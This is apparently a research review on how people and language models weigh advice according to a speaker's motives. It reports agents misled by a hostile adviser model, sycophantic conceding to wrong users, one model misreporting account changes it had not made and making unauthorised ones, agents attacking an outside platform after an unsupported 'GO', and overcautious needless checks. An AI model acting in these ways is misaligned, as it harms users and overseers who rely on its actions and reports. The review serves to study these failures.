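Oktar and colleagues first tried the credit-card story on 77 people. Participants trusted a recommendation more when it came from someone closer to them and less when the bonus was larger. With a stranger, their ratings fell below the neutral point, meaning they thought the card was worse than its rivals. In the example above, the listener's estimate never falls below its prior. The participants may have been too suspicious, or they may have guessed that companies pay large bonuses to push poor cards.

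In a larger study by the same team, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), 626 American adults read about a credit card, a house or a medicine. Each participant judged 16 recommendations, one for each combination of four speakers, who differed in closeness, and four payments the speaker could receive. In the credit-card story, the speakers were a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend and a romantic partner, and the payments were $0, $10, $100 and $1,000. Participants also rated each speaker's benevolence and the appeal of each payment, and the team put these ratings into the model.

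The model's average predictions correlated with participants' average answers at 0.96 for the card, 0.94 for the house and 0.99 for the medicine. The mean correlation for individual participants was lower, at 0.60. The high correlations show that trust rises and falls in the predicted pattern. They are weaker evidence that people trust by the right amount, because the team fitted three parameters to the answers, including one that rescaled the benevolence ratings.

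A much simpler rule, which subtracts the speaker's payment from the speaker's benevolence, explained 32% of the variation in answers, the same as the full model. The full model did better only at predicting how closeness softens the effect of a payment.

To separate the two explanations, the team ran a second experiment with 555 people in which the speaker's gain was also good news for the listener. The card company, for example, split the bonus equally between the person who recommended the card and the person who signed up. The model represents such links with a number ρ. When ρ is between 0 and 1,

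P(R_L = 1 | R_S = x) = (1 − ρ) × 0.5 + ρx

If ρ is 0.8 and the speaker gets the full bonus (x = 1), the card is good with probability 0.9 before anyone recommends it. If ρ is −0.8, the same bonus would lower the probability to 0.1, which would justify rating a stranger's card below neutral.

When the payoffs were shared, people trusted recommendations more as the bonus grew. The rational model's predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.96 in all three stories, while the subtraction rule's correlations were −0.59, −0.21 and −0.49. People can therefore take shared interests into account instead of discounting every speaker who has something to gain. However, the study explained the shared payoffs, corrected participants who misunderstood them, and excluded 83 people who did not grasp them, so it is weaker evidence about whether people notice shared interests on their own.

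### Advice and spied answers

A receiver has to recognise that a speaker has motives before weighing them. Wu and colleagues' first experiment tests this recognition with a game from Watson and Morgan's *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* (2024). Two players answer the same questions in turn. After a first attempt, the second player sees either advice from the first player, which may be a lie, or the first player's actual answer, which is called spying in the game.

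In the human version, competition between the players made advice less honest and reduced the influence of both advice and spied answers. Spied answers influenced players more than advice did when they had no choice about which they saw. When they could choose, they preferred to spy, but advice had more influence. Watson and Morgan had not expected this reversal, which suggests that people's tendency to give spied answers more weight is less stable than the comparison with models implies.

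Wu and colleagues used the version without a choice. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked at 20 images of blue and yellow circles and estimated how many more blue circles there were than yellow. The same model played both roles, and the first player got clearer images. The researchers measured how far the second player moved from its first guess towards the number it saw, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (adopting the number completely).

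Like people, both models moved less towards advice than towards spied answers. They also moved less when the players were competing than when they were cooperating, and this difference was larger than in people. The pattern held when the researchers changed the shapes and colours.

Reasoning step by step before answering made the models move further towards both advice and spied answers in every condition. With this reasoning, they moved more than 0.60 of the way in three of the four combinations of model and information, while people moved 0.34 of the way towards advice and 0.37 towards spied answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning can inadvertently increase trust in what others say.

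The human figures are a poor guide to how much the models should have trusted their partners. People's first guesses were correct 55% of the time, compared with 41% to 43% for Claude and 16% to 18% for GPT-4o, and a player that is usually wrong should rely more on a partner who saw a clearer image. Wu and colleagues found that models generally revised their guesses about as much after a correct first guess as after a wrong one. This doesn't make the human figures a better guide, because a player that can't tell whether its guess is right has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

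The models' first guesses were about equally accurate with and without reasoning, so accuracy cannot explain the effect of reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning increased their trust, but it does not show that it made them too trusting.

In the cooperative game, both players earned a dollar if either was right. Copying an honest partner's answer therefore earned nothing extra, because the pair already got paid whenever that answer was correct. The models' larger movements in this game show that they trusted a partner more than a rival, but those movements were not necessarily good play.

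### Sixteen speakers with different motives

In the second experiment, the researchers gave ten language models the card, house and medicine stories from the first human study by Oktar and colleagues. Each model rated the recommended option from 0 to 100 for each of the 16 speakers. In separate conversations, it rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how much each payment would matter to the speaker. The researchers put these ratings into the rational model and compared its predictions with the language model's ratings of the option. The language model made the decision itself in half of the conditions and advised a user in the other half.

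These are the average correlations:

| Language model | With people's judgements | With the rational model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (small) | 0.70 | 0.61 |
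| Llama 3.2-3B (small) | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3-4B (small) | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The four large non-reasoning language models made judgements close to people's. In 15 of 16 combinations of model, role and prompt, their judgements were closer to people's than the rational model's predictions were, even though those predictions used the language models' own ratings. Wu and colleagues infer that these language models share some human habits that the rational model leaves out.

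Reasoning models did worse, especially when advising a user. Correlation with the rational model fell by about 0.1 for o1 and o3-mini. For DeepSeek-R1 it fell from 0.79 to −0.14, which Wu and colleagues describe as complete insensitivity to the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives.

DeepSeek-R1 probably did not ignore the speakers entirely, because its judgements in the advising role still correlated with people's at 0.45. The rational model's predictions, built from DeepSeek-R1's own ratings, correlated with people's judgements at only 0.16. Part of the failure may therefore come from how DeepSeek-R1 rated trust and payments when asked about them separately, rather than from how it discounted the recommendations.

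The test conditions may also have hurt the reasoning models' scores. To save money, Wu and colleagues ran these models 10 times per condition and most others 40 times, so the reasoning models' averages are noisier. They also limited responses to 750 tokens (word fragments), and reasoning models often need far more than that before they answer. The lower scores are a reason to test reasoning models again but don't establish that reasoning weakens vigilance.

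### What a high correlation leaves open

A correlation measures whether trust rises and falls in the right pattern, but not whether its overall level is right. In the credit-card example, the vigilant listener's estimates were 0.69, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.68. A credulous receiver with estimates of 0.94, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.94 would correlate with them almost perfectly. But if signing up made sense only above 0.7, as buying the used car did, the vigilant listener would accept only the recommendation from a partner with no bonus, while the credulous receiver would accept all four.

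Wu and colleagues' results may show this problem. Step-by-step reasoning made models trust other players considerably more in the counting game, but it did not significantly change the correlations in the 16-speaker experiment. Reasoning may simply affect the two tasks differently, or it could have raised models' trust in every speaker by a similar amount, which would leave the correlations unchanged.

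The benchmark also doesn't test whether each model's view of the speakers is accurate. A model that rated strangers as deeply devoted to its welfare would score well as long as it trusted them accordingly. The comparison with people would reveal some of these errors, because if a model ranked the speakers oddly, its judgements would differ from people's, but it would not reveal that a model trusts everyone too much.

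The experiment's layout probably made vigilance easier. A model judged all 16 speakers in one conversation, so it could detect that only the payment and the relationship changed. When the researchers looked only at how judgements changed with the payment to the same speaker, the correlations were at least 0.97 for every large non-reasoning model. With just four payment levels, a model can score that high by steadily lowering its rating as the payment rises. A shopping agent typically meets one seller at a time, with nobody pointing out the commission.

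This experiment also cannot show whether language models reason about motives or simply subtract a speaker's payment from their benevolence. Its stories come from the human study in which that subtraction predicted people's answers about as well as the rational model did. Only the shared-payoff stories distinguished the two explanations, and Wu and colleagues did not use those. A language model that always subtracts would be too sceptical of, for example, the estate agent in one shared-payoff story, who earns a higher commission on houses that are also sold at a steep discount.

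How closely models agree with people may also depend on which traits a story varies. In the credit-card story, every speaker claims to have done a lot of research, so competence hardly varies. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) varied competence, benevolence and integrity across five scenarios, including lending money and hiring a babysitter. Both people and models placed more trust in people with better traits. But models usually treated benevolence as a clear advantage, while people relied much more on competence and integrity. In the loan and donation scenarios, some models counted benevolence strongly in a person's favour, while others gave it little weight or even counted it against them.

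Models and people can give similar answers while attributing different motives to a speaker. The title of *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) describes a mismatch of this kind in moral judgments.

People are an imperfect standard, since a model that matched them perfectly would presumably share their weaknesses. Cai and Wang's receivers trusted biased senders too much, and Jin and colleagues' receivers inferred too little from silence. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) had people guess the size and position of a hidden rectangle from clues given by informants with different intentions, and reported limitations in how people reason about random and deliberately misleading evidence.

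### Sponsored videos

In their third experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the short stories with real advertising. They took 300 random sponsored segments from YouTube and had GPT-4o rewrite the transcripts without brand names, so that models could not rely on prior information about a product. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B then read each transcript along with the video's title and the channel's description. In separate conversations, they rated the product's quality, the value of the deal to the YouTuber, and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers.

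The researchers again put the last two ratings into the rational model and compared its predictions with the quality ratings. The correlations were below 0.2 for every language model and prompt. The researchers then added a sentence asking the language model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The table shows the range over four prompts for each language model.

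| Language model | Original prompts | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The sentence raised the correlation in all 12 cases, and eight of the increases were statistically significant. The average correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.18. Even at the highest correlation, 0.31, the rational model accounted for less than 10% of the variation in quality ratings.

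The wording mattered somewhat. The team also tested two other wordings on GPT-4o, one asking what the speaker was trying to achieve and the other asking whether the recommendation might be biased. Both generally worked less well than naming intentions and incentives, although the first did better in one of the four prompts (0.18 against 0.14).

Language models' answers fitted the rational model less well when pitches were longer. Using the added sentence, the researchers compared the shortest quarter of the transcripts with the longest, and the fit was better for the shortest quarter in 10 of 12 comparisons. When GPT-4o answered directly and for itself, for example, the correlation was 0.39 for short transcripts and almost exactly 0 for long ones. In the other two comparisons, both correlations were zero apart from rounding error, so they can't be used to judge the effect of length. Each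 quarter contained only about 75 videos, so the individual gaps are uncertain, but all ten were in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues conclude that extra information distracts models from the speaker's motives. This is plausible, but the fall from around 0.8 or 0.9 to below 0.2 probably overstates the loss of vigilance. The 16 speakers ranged from a partner with no bonus to a stranger earning $1,000, whereas every speaker in the videos was a YouTuber with a sponsor. When motives vary less between speakers, they explain less of the variation in judgements, even for a receiver that weighs them perfectly.

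The products also varied. A transcript may describe a generous free trial or a feature that rivals lack, and a sensible buyer would use that information. The rational model includes only trust and incentives, so a language model that uses anything else in the transcript counts as departing from it. Longer transcripts probably contain more such information, which could also explain the effect of length. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models may have been responding to information about competence that their benchmark lacks.

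The effect of the added sentence supports the view that models had been neglecting motives, because otherwise a reminder should have changed little. But the team added the sentence to all three questions, so it may have changed the ratings used to calculate the benchmark as well as the judgements of quality. The shared cue could make the three answers agree more closely without making any of them more accurate.

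The experiment had no human participants and no measure of the products' true quality. It therefore cannot show whether people would have done better, whether models thought too highly of the advertised products, or whether the extra sentence would lead to better purchases. A reminder that made a model dismiss good products along with bad ones could also raise the correlation.

### Evidence from newer models

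The ten models that Wu and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are well behind those in use at the end of 2026. No published study appears to have repeated the three experiments on current models. *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to the teaching of translation, but mainly tested models from the same generation, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' age matters most for the finding about reasoning, since most leading models now reason before answering.

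Recent studies of related skills have mixed results on how much a speaker's identity affects models. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rated the logic of the same comments, each labeled with a source. The labels biased people more than the models. Ignoring the source is correct in this task because an argument is equally valid whoever makes it. The result doesn't show whether these models would consider the source when they should, as with a paid recommendation.

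*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tested six models on claims about spiritual and natural matters and found that they relied on the source more than people did. The models trusted a spiritual leader over a scientist on New Age statements, and switched to the scientist only when the statements were worded in terms of physics. A forecaster with a record of accurate predictions gained their trust on natural explanations but not on spiritual ones. The study tested how models judge who is likely to know about a subject, so it doesn't show how they would treat an expert who stood to earn a commission.

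The closest recent parallel to the YouTube results is *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which examines how models treat the quality of evidence. It reports more than a million trials on six models from four families. In each discussion, several sources disagreed, and one backed its claim with a made-up statistic, such as an impossibly narrow confidence interval. The models reliably detected such fabrications in isolation, but treated them as valid when combining several sources. Some models endorsed the source even after noting the fabrication in their reasoning.

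As in Wu and colleagues' experiments, models showed an ability in a simple test but did not apply it to their judgements in a more crowded setting. Robinson and colleagues similarly found that agents followed an adviser's harmful advice even though they could evaluate the actions it recommended.

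## Harmful advice during a task, and why agents follow it

In the experiments on motives, models gave ratings and estimates. Robinson and colleagues instead had six models work as agents on three kinds of task while another model commented on every decision they made.

In the four website tasks, the agent reads text copied from real web pages and follows one link at a time to try to reach a safe download of a video game demo. It fails if it lands on a page with a virus or a scam, or if it runs out of moves. In the ten listing tasks, it must pick the best of four adverts for the same item, one of which is a scam. In the ten code tasks, it must pick one of four proposed changes to a program. One change repairs a security flaw, and the others either add new flaws or only appear to repair the existing one. The agent can read the code but cannot run it.

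The adviser is GPT-5, which writes one or two sentences before each of the agent's decisions. It sees everything the agent sees and also knows the right answer. Under one set of instructions it gives helpful advice, and under the other it steers the agent away from the best option or towards the worst. The agent's prompt describes the advice only as what "another player" thinks the agent should do, so the agent knows nothing about the adviser's aims or record.

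One listing task offered four 1969 Chevrolet Camaros, including a convertible at $40,000, about half the price of the more expensive cars. The helpful adviser warned that the price was suspiciously low. The harmful adviser praised the same car for having no rust and a long-term owner, and presented the low price as a saving.

The instructions did not forbid the adviser from lying, so the experiment measures more than selective disclosure. The agents also had more information than the receivers in most of the earlier experiments. They could read the full listings and code, and so could check much of the advice against them.

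### How far the advice moved the agents

Harmful advice cut the average success rate from 71.2% to 30.6%, while helpful advice raised it to 91.1%. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved without advice and with harmful advice.

| Model | Websites | Listings | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 58 → 25 | 67 → 30 | 77 → 35 | 67 → 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67 → 25 | 67 → 10 | 73 → 35 | 69 → 23 |
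| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100 → 25 | 60 → 20 | 60 → 30 | 73 → 25 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 → 75 | 63 → 20 | 60 → 45 | 74 → 47 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75 → 25 | 80 → 20 | 60 → 40 | 72 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75 → 0 | 70 → 30 | 70 → 60 | 72 → 30 |
| Average | 79 → 29 | 68 → 22 | 67 → 41 | 71 → 31 |

With harmful advice, the agents were right 22% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected from choosing listings at random.

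The loss was smallest on code changes, at 25.8 points. The models' skill at reading code may have protected them, but the adviser's instructions also differed between tasks. The adviser had to argue for one particular bad deal on listings, but only against the best change on code. In the paper's code example, it found fault with all four changes and only hinted at a favourite, which gave the agent no obvious wrong answer to adopt.

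Helpful advice brought nearly every model to a perfect score on code changes. Qwen3.8-27B gained the most, an average of 28.3 points across the three tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 gained an average of only 3.3 points, and its success on listings fell from 70% to 60%.

Being good at a task did not reliably protect a model from harmful advice. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash both solved every website task without advice, but with harmful advice DeepSeek solved 25% and Gemini 75%. The correlation between skill and resistance was weak, at 0.28, and would be about −0.15 without Gemini's website score. The six models' average scores without advice lie within about seven points of each other, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a much stronger model would resist better.

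Whether an agent gains from listening depends on who is likely to be advising it. If a share h of advisers is helpful and the rest are harmful, these agents' average success with advice is

0.911h + 0.306(1 − h)

This exceeds the 0.712 they achieve alone only when h is above about 0.67. An agent that mostly meets honest advisers could therefore score higher than it would alone, even though it trusts advice too readily. In a marketplace where a third or more of the advice is hostile, it would do better to ignore all advice, and better still to distinguish honest advice from hostile advice.

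The numbers for individual models are rough because a single website task is worth 25 points. Claude's fall from 75% to zero amounts to three tasks. All the advice came from one model, and the agents had to reply with only a letter or number, so they could not argue with the adviser in writing. In a supplementary test on ten puzzles from the box-pushing game Sokoban, harmful advice lowered success by a smaller 20.0 points on average, and success did not fall for Qwen3.8-27B or Claude Opus 4.8.

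### How people respond to suggestions

Robinson and colleagues did not test people, so their results cannot show whether a human shopper or programmer would have resisted the same advice. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) includes a human comparison, though in a simpler setting and with older models.

Players choose one of several baskets. Each basket holds 0 to 10 of each kind of prize, and the prizes have different point values that add up to 30. The contents start hidden, and a player loses 2 points for each number they reveal. In some rounds, players see a suggestion such as "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!"

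The suggestion is always true but selective, because it reveals only the largest number in the basket. When it appears at the start of a round, the game picks the suggested basket at random, so on average that basket is worth no more than any other. A player who always took the suggestion would earn about 150 points, the same as by choosing blindly.

People took these early suggestions 37% of the time, while the eight models' rates ranged from 62% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99% for Claude 3 Haiku. The suggestions didn't hurt people's scores. People earned about 172 points with an early suggestion and 171 without one. GPT-4o matched people when there was no suggestion, but no model earned more than 159 points with an early one, so GPT-4o scored at least 12 points lower with an early suggestion than without one.

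The models were not more suggestible than people in every condition. When the suggestion came after the player had already picked a basket, people switched to it 34% of the time, compared with 13% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 15% for o3-mini. In another version, the default was the basket with the most prizes overall. People ended up with it 88% of the time and several models always did, but here following the suggestion helped. People earned about 175 points and the models between 176 and 180.

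These results show that the models tested relied more than people did on an early, favourable fact. They are weaker evidence about trust in an adviser, because the suggestion came from the game, not from a speaker who stood to gain from it. The models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have repeated the human comparison on current models.

### Telling a correction from pressure

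Robinson and colleagues' agents did better with helpful advice and worse with harmful advice, as would an agent that follows any advice it hears. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for distinguishing between how well an agent tells good challenges from bad ones and how readily it gives in to challenges in general.

Seven models answered questions in subjects such as law, health and mathematics. The team kept only the questions that a model answered the same way every time. A scripted user then disagreed, pushing for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated itself or named a textbook, without giving an argument.

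Let H be how often a model concedes when the user is right, and F how often it concedes when the user is wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying yes-or-no judgements, turns these into two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means the model gives in easily, and a positive c means it tends not to.

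For example, one agent might concede to 93% of users who are right and 69% of those who are wrong, while another concedes to 31% and 7%. The two are equally good at telling who is right (d′ is 1 for both), even though the second looks far more resistant. The first errs towards credulity and the second towards over-scepticism.

| Model | Conceded to a wrong user | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|
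| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro | at most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | 53% to 81% | below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% | below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% to 100% | too close to the ceiling to estimate |

The ranges cover the different kinds of pressure. All the models except the two GPT-6 models also accepted at least 79% of corrections from users who were right, so a test that measured only willingness to accept correction would have ranked the most gullible models highest.

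Five of the seven models conceded more readily when the user named a textbook than when the user simply disagreed, although the models could not look the book up. Naming a textbook also lowered discrimination in four of them. The second result is more surprising, because the user named real textbooks when right and invented ones when wrong, so a model that recognised the real books should have discriminated better.

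Forceful wording did little to make models concede more often. When the pressure rose over several turns, models were almost always most likely to concede at the first challenge. The two GPT-6 models conceded less often to stronger statements than to milder ones.

In a second study, the same models worked as customer-support agents. Company policy let them change an account's email address only after the system had confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven never changed an address without confirmation, in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of confirmed requests. One of the five was Llama, which had abandoned almost every correct answer in the first study.

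The two smallest Ministral models did worse. The 3B model made unauthorised changes in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the customer claimed authority. The 8B model rarely made an unauthorised change, but it refused half of the confirmed requests and often reported changes it had not made.

The policy specified which evidence counted and the system supplied it, so the agents never had to decide whether to trust the customer. That may be why their readiness to believe others when answering questions did not carry over to their actions. Agents without such a rule can mistake an unsupported claim for permission. Robinson and colleagues describe a case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not attack the outside system. After another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board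 with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took the message as authorisation and ran the code.

Basta and colleagues also instructed three of the models to change an answer only if a fresh check or verifiable evidence supported the change. When users claimed authority, Llama's rate of conceding to wrong users fell from 97% to 11%, but its rate of accepting valid corrections also fell, from 99% to 38%. Of the three models, only Llama got better at distinguishing valid corrections from wrong ones. GPT-6 Luna mainly became more reluctant to change any answer, and the 3B Ministral's rate of conceding hardly changed.

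### Models that can judge the advice they follow

Robinson and colleagues tested whether agents follow harmful advice because they cannot see that the recommended action is bad. They asked the same six models to rate the recommended action from −1 (it works against the goal) to +1 (it is the best step towards the goal). On average, the models gave −0.47 to the harmful adviser's actions and +0.54 to the helpful adviser's. Every model rated the helpful actions significantly higher.

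| Task | Rating of harmful action | Rating of helpful action | Success lost to harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | −0.62 | +0.05 | 50.0 points |
| Listings | −0.48 | +0.65 | 46.1 points |
| Code changes | −0.32 | +0.92 | 25.8 points |

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents fail through naive trust rather than an inability to judge. Two other facts support this conclusion. Without advice, the agents solved most of the same tasks, so they had the knowledge they needed. Both remedies the team tried recovered part of the lost success without giving the agents new facts about the task.

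The averages suggest that judgement still matters. Gemini 3.6 Flash separated good actions from bad ones most sharply, with a gap of 1.53 between their ratings, and it also lost the least success to harmful advice. Across the six models, the correlation between this gap and the success lost is about −0.8, but most of that comes from Gemini, so the evidence is weak. The tasks follow the same pattern, with the gap widest for code changes, where agents lost the least success, and narrowest for websites, where they lost the most.

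Models could also have rated many harmful actions highly even though the average rating was −0.47. The paper does not report how often an agent followed advice that it had itself rated as bad, which would be the most direct evidence of misplaced trust. A rating prompt in the appendix gives the model only the proposed action, without the adviser's argument. If the test used the same format, the adviser's persuasive wording could explain part of the difference between how models rated actions and which actions they chose.

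When models are given numbers for a partner's reliability, they often err by trusting the partner too little. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 simulated collaborations. In each, the model made three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it, and the prompt described how the partner behaves and the cost of each option. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in all three decisions in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

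Many of their errors came from too much caution. In 32 scenarios where no check was worth its price, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Robinson and colleagues' agents, which received a persuasive message but no reliability figures, erred towards trust. Current models are therefore not credulous in every setting, but they seem to have more trouble when they aren't told how reliable the other party is.

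### Training that rewards agreement

Robinson and colleagues suggest that agents learn naive trust from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the language model may learn to agree. Cherep and colleagues offer the same explanation for the effect of their suggestions, but neither team tested it.

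The first part of this explanation, that such training can increase agreement with a user's false beliefs, has good support. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived when it happens. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer y by a factor that grows with its reward r(y):

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β r(y))

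β measures how strongly training favours answers with higher reward. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user's false claim earns Δ more reward than every answer that corrects it. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(βΔ). With βΔ = 1, a model that agreed 40% of the time before training agrees 64% of the time after it. A model that was nearly certain of the truth and agreed 1% of the time still agrees less than 3% of the time. The same bias in the reward therefore increases agreement most where the model was unsure.

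In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they considered.

Learning to please users may lead models to trust advisers, but this remains a conjecture. The adviser in Robinson and colleagues' work was "another player", whereas the reward in RLHF comes from people judging answers to their own requests. A model could therefore learn to agree with its user without learning to believe anyone else.

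If agents followed harmful advice mainly to please the user, a wrong suggestion from the user should influence them more than one from another player. One comparison points the other way. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user to tasks in six existing benchmarks. The largest relative drop in success was 46.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on terminal tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 lost between 6% and 16% of its score on each benchmark, but it lost 58% of its success when the harmful advice came from another player, in the study by Robinson and colleagues.

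The two experiments differ too much for this to be conclusive. In one, the user's suggestion was a sentence or two on most benchmarks, and many of the agents had tools for checking it. In the other, the adviser wrote a new argument for each decision, and the agents had no tools.

Research on stated beliefs also complicates the training explanation. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested 16 open models with questions that included someone's stated belief. Models trained to follow instructions tended to rely on that belief less than base models, which lack that training, and larger models relied on it less than smaller ones. This makes it hard to attribute credulity in general to instruction training. However, instruction training covers more than RLHF, so part of it could still encourage agreement.

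### Letting claims pass

Another explanation is that a model treats a claim as accepted unless something prompts it to object. *Accommodation and epistemic vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses this idea to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. The idea comes from what linguists call accommodation. Listeners normally accept what a speaker takes for granted, because disputing every assumption would make conversation impossible.

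There is some evidence for this account in the case of users' beliefs. Chu and Huang say the paper examines how a source's credibility and the framing of a claim affect models' vigilance. Nobody appears to have tested the account on advice that one agent gives another during a task.

Accommodation would fit the rating results well. When an agent is asked to rate an action, the action's merits are the topic, whereas an agent choosing between listings can let the adviser's assumptions pass. Accommodation fits the form of the advice less well, because the harmful adviser's recommendation is the main point of its message and what the agent has to decide on, so the agent is not overlooking a background assumption. Accommodation could still explain why the agent accepts supporting details, such as the claim that a car is rust-free.

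### A weak signal for bad motives

An agent may also fail to suspect an adviser because the model hardly represents the idea of a bad motive. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) looked for evidence of this inside Gemma 4 12B, a small open model.

The model read about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never happened. The doctor keeps quiet in some versions and reports the fraud in others. The model then rated how far each of four motives explained the doctor's behaviour. When the doctor reported the fraud, the model rated self-interest lower and concern for others higher than people did. It also rated the wish to harm the colleague lower than people did, by 0.47 to 0.97 points on a six-point scale.

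The model might have detected a bad motive but learned not to mention it. To test this, Wu and Shi trained linear probes, simple statistical tools that measure a particular feature in a model's internal activity. They put the probes' readings and the model's ratings on a common scale, where 1 matches texts that state the motive outright and 0 matches texts that state a contrasting motive.

When the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic or to the authorities, the internal readings for intent to harm were 0.10 and 0.16, and the ratings were −0.02 and 0.01. The differences were not statistically significant. Because the internal readings were also low, the ratings did not seem to leave out a suspicion that the model represented internally. When the story explicitly said that the doctor wanted to harm his colleague, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, so the probe could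 detect the motive when it was present.

For good motives, the ratings were much higher than the internal readings. When the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic, for example, concern for others had a rating of 0.79 and an internal reading of 0.05.

The model could identify malice as a motive when the story gave a reason for it. In a similar story about an insurance employee, people explaining the behaviour in their own words named a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, while the model did so in at most 1%. After Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55% and 93%.

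This could help explain Robinson and colleagues' results, because their agents had no information that would have given the adviser a reason to mislead. It would also fit Wu, Liu and colleagues' finding that models gave more weight to a YouTuber's motives when prompted to consider them. But the evidence is indirect. Wu and Shi measured the internal signal in one model, using stories about whistleblowers, who may well deserve a charitable reading. Four Claude models gave similarly charitable ratings, but their internal activity could not be inspected.

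Wu and Shi also added a pattern associated with intent to harm directly to the model's internal activity, which raised its ratings of that motive to the human level. Nobody has yet tested whether a model altered this way would follow harmful advice less often, or whether it would also start rejecting good advice.

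## Markets where sellers know more than buyers

Robinson and colleagues' agents could check much of the harmful advice against the listings and code in front of them, but a buyer in a market often can't check a seller's claims until it has paid. Its losses depend both on how readily it believes the seller and on how well it searches, compares offers and bargains. Five simulated markets, published between October 2025 and May 2026, give some evidence on which of these accounts for more of language model buyers' losses.

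### How hidden quality can destroy a market

George Akerlof explained the basic problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 10. A car of quality q is worth q to its owner and 1.5q to a buyer, so every sale would create value. Only the owner knows q, and no document can prove it.

If every car were for sale, the average quality would be 5 and a buyer would pay up to 7.5. But at that price, owners of cars above 7.5 would rather keep them. The remaining cars average 3.75 and are worth about 5.6 to a buyer. Once the price falls to 5.6, more of the better cars leave the market. In general, the cars for sale at a price of p have an average quality of p/2 and are worth 0.75p to a buyer. That is always less than the price, so nobody trades.

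If owners could prove their cars' quality, those with good cars would do so, and buyers would infer from the others' silence that their cars were worse. Without proof, bad cars drive good ones out of the market even if no seller lies. Trade stops because buyers reason correctly about who is willing to sell. Few sales therefore don't necessarily mean that buyers are too sceptical, and brisk trade can be a sign of credulity.

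The buyer of a credence good cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the seller provided the right service, whereas the buyer of a bad car finds out when it breaks down. If a garage replaces a gearbox and the car runs well, the owner still doesn't know whether a cheap adjustment would have fixed it. Medical treatment and legal advice are also credence goods.

A seller of credence goods can cheat in three ways. It can undertreat, by selling a cheap service that doesn't solve the problem; overtreat, by selling an expensive service when a cheap one would do; or overcharge, by providing the cheap service and billing for the expensive one. The buyer notices undertreatment, because the problem remains.

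### Repairs that the buyer cannot judge

Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with a November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 as every buyer and seller. The prompts used neutral labels, but the rules are easier to follow if the sellers are garages and the buyers are car owners.

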